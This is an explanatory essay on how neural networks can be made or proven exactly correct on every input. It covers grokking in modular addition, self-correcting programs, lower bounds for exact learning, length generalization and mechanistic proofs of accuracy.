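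Networks usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. If the network's top choice is wrong, the right answer has probability at most one half, so the loss on that pair is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A mean loss below 0.69/12,769, about 0.000054, therefore guarantees the right answer on all 12,769 pairs.

The threshold is useful only for small tables. There are 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits, and nobody can measure an error rate of 1 in 10⁴⁰. Uneven probabilities lower the threshold further, because it depends on the rarest input.

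### Learning a table from part of it

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon got all of these roughly 3,800 pairs right but did badly on the other 8,900. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

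The most closely studied network had a mean loss of 0.00000024 on the unseen pairs. A single wrong answer would have made it at least 0.000078, so the network was right on all of them. Low training loss didn't guarantee this, because a network that stored the 3,800 training answers and guessed the rest would have fitted the training data equally well and been wrong on 69% of the table.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the network's parameters:

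1. The network represents each number a as an angle, 2πka/113, by its sine and cosine. The whole number k is the frequency.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs to get those of 2πk(a + b)/113. A sum above 113 passes the starting point of the circle, so the angle already reflects the remainder.
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.
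4. It adds up the scores for several frequencies.

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.9985, so a tiny disturbance could make the wrong answer win. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they all have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59.

Removing these five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the network's final scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, which lowered the loss on unseen pairs to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

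The mechanism covers unseen pairs because the score depends only on a + b − c. The gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer is therefore the same for every pair, so a network that followed the formula exactly would be right on all 12,769 pairs or on none. A real network only approximates the formula, but it makes a mistake only where its deviation is larger than the gap.

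The training loss alone doesn't favour this mechanism over a stored table, since both can fit the training pairs. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. A training loss close to zero provides almost no gradient, but weight decay still favours solutions that need smaller parameters. The network first memorized the training pairs, then gradually built the Fourier mechanism, and finally lost the memorized answers. The sudden rise in test accuracy came in this last phase.

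Their networks didn't grok without regularization, the general term for such pressure towards simpler solutions. (They cite work by Thilak and co-authors suggesting that the optimizer alone can sometimes have this effect.) Weight decay, like the word "simplest" in Conant and Ashby's theorem, excludes ways of succeeding that lack the structure.

Training on average loss doesn't select a unique structure, though. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer transformers used three to eight frequencies, while simpler networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as the modulus (56 for a modulus of 113). Changing the training settings could also produce a different circuit. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the emergence of Fourier features in two-layer networks to a "lottery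 ticket" mechanism, in which random starting values favour some parts of a network over others.

### Correcting a program that is usually right

For some functions, a system that is right on average can be made reliable on every input without further training. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, developed a way to do this for ordinary computer programs.

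It applies to linear functions, for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Suppose f(x) is 5x modulo 113, and a program P computes it correctly except at x = 7. To find f(7), one can draw a random number r and compute

P(7 + r) − P(r).

This is wrong only if r is 0 or 7, which happens 2 times in 113. The original program always fails on input 7, but the corrected one gets it right 98% of the time.

Whatever x is, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any number. If P is wrong on 1% of inputs, each of the two calls has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the answer is wrong at most 2% of the time for every x. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to at most 0.12% with three runs and about 4 in 10 million with nine.

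The argument works for any average error below a quarter, regardless of the number of possible inputs, whereas the finite-domain threshold requires an error below the probability of the rarest input.

Multiplication needs four calls, because

xy = (x + r)(y + s) − (x + r)s − r(y + s) + rs.

If r and s are random, each of the four products is a multiplication of two random numbers. A program that multiplies correctly 99% of the time thus gives an answer that is right at least 96% of the time on every pair, before any voting. The correction itself uses only addition and subtraction. (For the same reason, the method is pointless for addition, since the corrector would have to add.)

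A function is random self-reducible if one can efficiently compute its value at any point from its values at a few random points. In *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions*, Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues (1991) extended the approach to polynomials. For example, modulo a large prime, the values of a cubic polynomial at x + r, x + 2r, x + 3r and x + 4r, for a random nonzero r, determine its value at x.

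The user also needs evidence that the program is usually right. By the 3/n rule, if 300 random tests produce no failures, the user can be 95% confident that the program errs on at most 1% of inputs. If the right answers aren't available, the user can test whether P(x + y) equals P(x) + P(y) for random x and y. A program that rarely fails this test agrees with some linear function on most inputs. A program that computed 3x would pass too, so the user must also check that P(x + 1) − P(x) is usually 5. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains that both the tester and the corrector can be made as reliable as the user chooses.

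The method fails when the answer at one input has no useful relation to the answers elsewhere. An extreme case is the function that is 1 if a string of bits is all zeros and 0 otherwise. For strings of 100 bits, a program that always outputs 0 is wrong on one input in about 10³⁰, and its answers on random strings don't help with the exception. The method fails on arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, for the same reason. It probably also fails on many rare disturbances. A linear regulator's response to two disturbances together is the sum of its responses to each, but the right response to a drone's sensor failure isn't a combination of the right responses to ordinary flights.

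### What random examples can't settle

In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) use the all-zeros function to distinguish statistical learning, which has an average-case success condition, from exact learning, which has a worst-case one and so requires the right answer on every input. The term "exact learning" comes from Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s. They argue that reliable deductive reasoning requires exact learning, and that training for average performance can't be expected to provide it.

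The main lower bound has a short proof. Suppose two candidate rules give different answers only on a set of inputs with total probability q. A sample of fewer than 1/(2q) examples misses this set more than half of the time, and the data are then the same under both rules. The learner's guess must be wrong for at least one of them, so it fails on one of the rules with probability at least one quarter.

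The rules "x is greater than y" and "x is greater than or equal to y" differ only when x = y. For 16-bit numbers, this happens once in 65,536 random pairs, so a learner needs at least 32,768 random examples to identify either rule reliably. A learner that picks the wrong rule has an error rate of 0.0015% but fails on every tie. For 50-bit numbers, the minimum is about 560 trillion examples. Wider coverage of the inputs wouldn't solve the problem, because every pair already has a positive probability of being sampled.

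A learner biased towards the right rule would need fewer examples, but György and colleagues show that common training methods have no such bias. Swapping the two numbers and reversing the labels turns one rule into the other. A standard fully connected network with suitable random starting weights treats all input positions alike and both labels alike, so it can't favour either rule before it is trained on a tie.

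In the modular addition network, by contrast, weight decay favoured a regular solution, and the network was exact because the real table is regular. If the table had differed in a single entry outside the training set, the training data would have been identical, so training would have produced the same network, which would have been wrong on that entry.

The lower bounds therefore apply to random examples and learners without the right inductive bias. György and colleagues discuss ways around them. If a learner finds the linear boundary with the widest gap between two classes, 2d + 2 well-chosen examples are enough to determine any linear rule on d bits. Learning to compare two 16-bit numbers then takes at most 66 examples, compared with tens of thousands of random ones. But choosing the examples requires knowing the rule, and the right choice also depends on the learner.

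The usual loss function can work against exactness. Guy Van den Broeck started a transformer with weights that solved a logical reasoning problem exactly, and found that training it to predict the next token on examples of the problem could destroy that solution.

György and colleagues have weaker evidence about commercial language models, because it comes from tests of earlier models. They acknowledge that newer models often fix the reported failures. They doubt that the fixes are fundamental, but that is a judgement about future failures, and the theorems don't establish it.

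### Exact learning with gradient descent

Gradient descent can learn exact procedures if the developer breaks them into small steps. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves this for two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, where training is much simpler to analyze.

For binary addition, each training example describes a local rule, such as what happens to one pair of bits or to one carry, rather than a complete sum. Learning to add two 10-bit numbers takes 40 examples, four for each bit position, although there are over a million possible pairs of such numbers. The trained network carries out one step at a time, using its output as the input to the next step, and finishes the addition in at most 20 steps.

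The network handles a new sum by matching its parts to the training examples. The matching examples push each output bit towards the right answer, while others interfere slightly. For addition, the proof requires fewer than 4 interfering examples, and there is at most one. The sign of the network's average output is therefore right for every bit of every sum.

Individual networks vary because their starting weights are random, so the method averages the outputs of many networks and rounds each bit to 0 or 1. The number of networks needed grows with the square of the number of bits. With enough of them, the method is right on all inputs at once with probability as close to 1 as desired.

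Rounding stops small errors from building up. A procedure that instead got each step wrong 0.1% of the time would get 98% of 20-step additions right, but only about 65% of multiplications of two 10-bit numbers, which take up to 430 steps.

Back de Luca and colleagues prove the same result for multiplication and for an instruction called "subtract and branch if negative", which alone is enough to build any computation. But these are existence proofs for a carefully prepared training set, where the developer already knows the algorithm and must encode the examples so that they don't overlap. In ordinary training, a network is given questions and answers and has to learn the steps itself.

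### Longer inputs

A network that is perfect on numbers of one length may still fail on longer ones. For example, a network might work out each digit of a sum from its own column and the five columns to the right, assuming no carry if those columns don't determine whether there is one. It would fail on 9,999,999,999 + 1, where the carry passes through nine columns. A carry passes through a column only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens a tenth of the time, so the network fails on about one in 15,000 random 20-digit sums. A training set of 10,000 such sums would contain none of these failures about half the time. On 1,000-digit numbers, the network fails on about one sum in 220.

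If training includes only sums of up to 20 digits, longer sums are outside the support of the training distribution. To handle every length, a network needs a step that it can repeat as often as the input requires.

György and colleagues report that two 2024 studies, by Lee and co-authors and by McLeish and co-authors, made major advances in training transformers on multi-digit addition or multiplication. Neither study achieved perfect accuracy on longer inputs, despite simplifying the tasks and adding task-specific features. In a related study of logical reasoning, Zhang and co-authors found that networks with perfect scores on new examples from the training distribution fell to chance on other distributions. The networks could represent the correct solution, but training did not find it.

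Some of the evidence is positive. According to Back de Luca and colleagues, an architecture called the Neural GPU learned binary addition and multiplication in 2016 and generalized to sequences longer than those it had seen, though this generalization wasn't guaranteed. Other researchers have set a transformer's weights by hand so that it does arithmetic across input lengths. Back de Luca and colleagues' own networks have fixed memory, so longer inputs require retraining.

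### Proving that a network is right

For a small enough task, one can certify a network's accuracy by running it on every input. Larger tasks have too many inputs for this to be practical, so some researchers try to prove accuracy from the network's parameters and an account of its mechanism.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks gave more than three times as much attention to each number as to the one below it, and then copied the number that received the most attention. The researchers turned parts of this explanation into proofs of the networks' performance.

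One proof uses the fact that a network of this type must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three distinct numbers, which greatly reduces the number of cases to check. Proofs that take less computation use more of the mechanism and assume the worst case for whatever the mechanism doesn't explain.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied 100 networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Their proof constructs an idealized network that follows the proposed mechanism exactly. As with the Fourier scores, the gap between this network's score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one is the same for every pair, so a single run is enough to measure it. The proof also bounds how far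 the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. The real network must be right on every pair for which the gap is larger than this bound.

| Task | Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of four numbers (Gross and colleagues) | Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ operations |
| Largest of four numbers | Check simpler sequences | 95.3% | 2²⁵ operations |
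| Largest of four numbers | Use more of the mechanism | 70.2% | 2²¹ operations |
| Combining rearrangements (Wu and colleagues) | Run all 14,400 inputs | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Combining rearrangements | Compare with the idealized network | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The last figure averages two very different groups. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing for about half. Many networks in the second group deviated from the proposed mechanism, although running every input showed that they were just as accurate. Proofs based on explanations from earlier research guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network, which exposed gaps in explanations that had seemed plausible.

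A proven error bound can be loose even when the explanation of the mechanism is largely correct. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that add modulo 59 using a variant of the Fourier mechanism. They found that one layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of a rectangle under a curve. In their main network, the approximation was off by 3–5%. The best bound they could prove without trying every input was 48–70%, because they had no efficient way to show that errors in neighbouring regions partly cancel.

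An accuracy bound is an average-case statement, because accuracy is the share of inputs the network gets right. For the largest-of-four networks, a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on up to about 790,000 inputs. It limits the average error no more tightly than 64 random trials without a failure, which give the same figure with 95% confidence. But a proof like that of Wu and colleagues also identifies which inputs it covers, and the network can't fail on those.

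Random sampling is an inefficient way to show that a network makes no errors. If a network were wrong on just one of the 16.8 million sequences, finding that error with 95% probability would take about 50 million random draws, three times as many runs as testing every sequence once. A proof of full accuracy could in principle take less computation than either method, but all of these examples involve single-layer networks and tasks small enough to check exhaustively.

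Gross and colleagues identify small unexplained errors that accumulate as a key obstacle to going further. When a proof assumes that the errors in each part of a network combine in the worst possible way, the total can be orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee useless. They suggest that future work might instead estimate how errors typically combine, but the result would no longer be guaranteed for every input.
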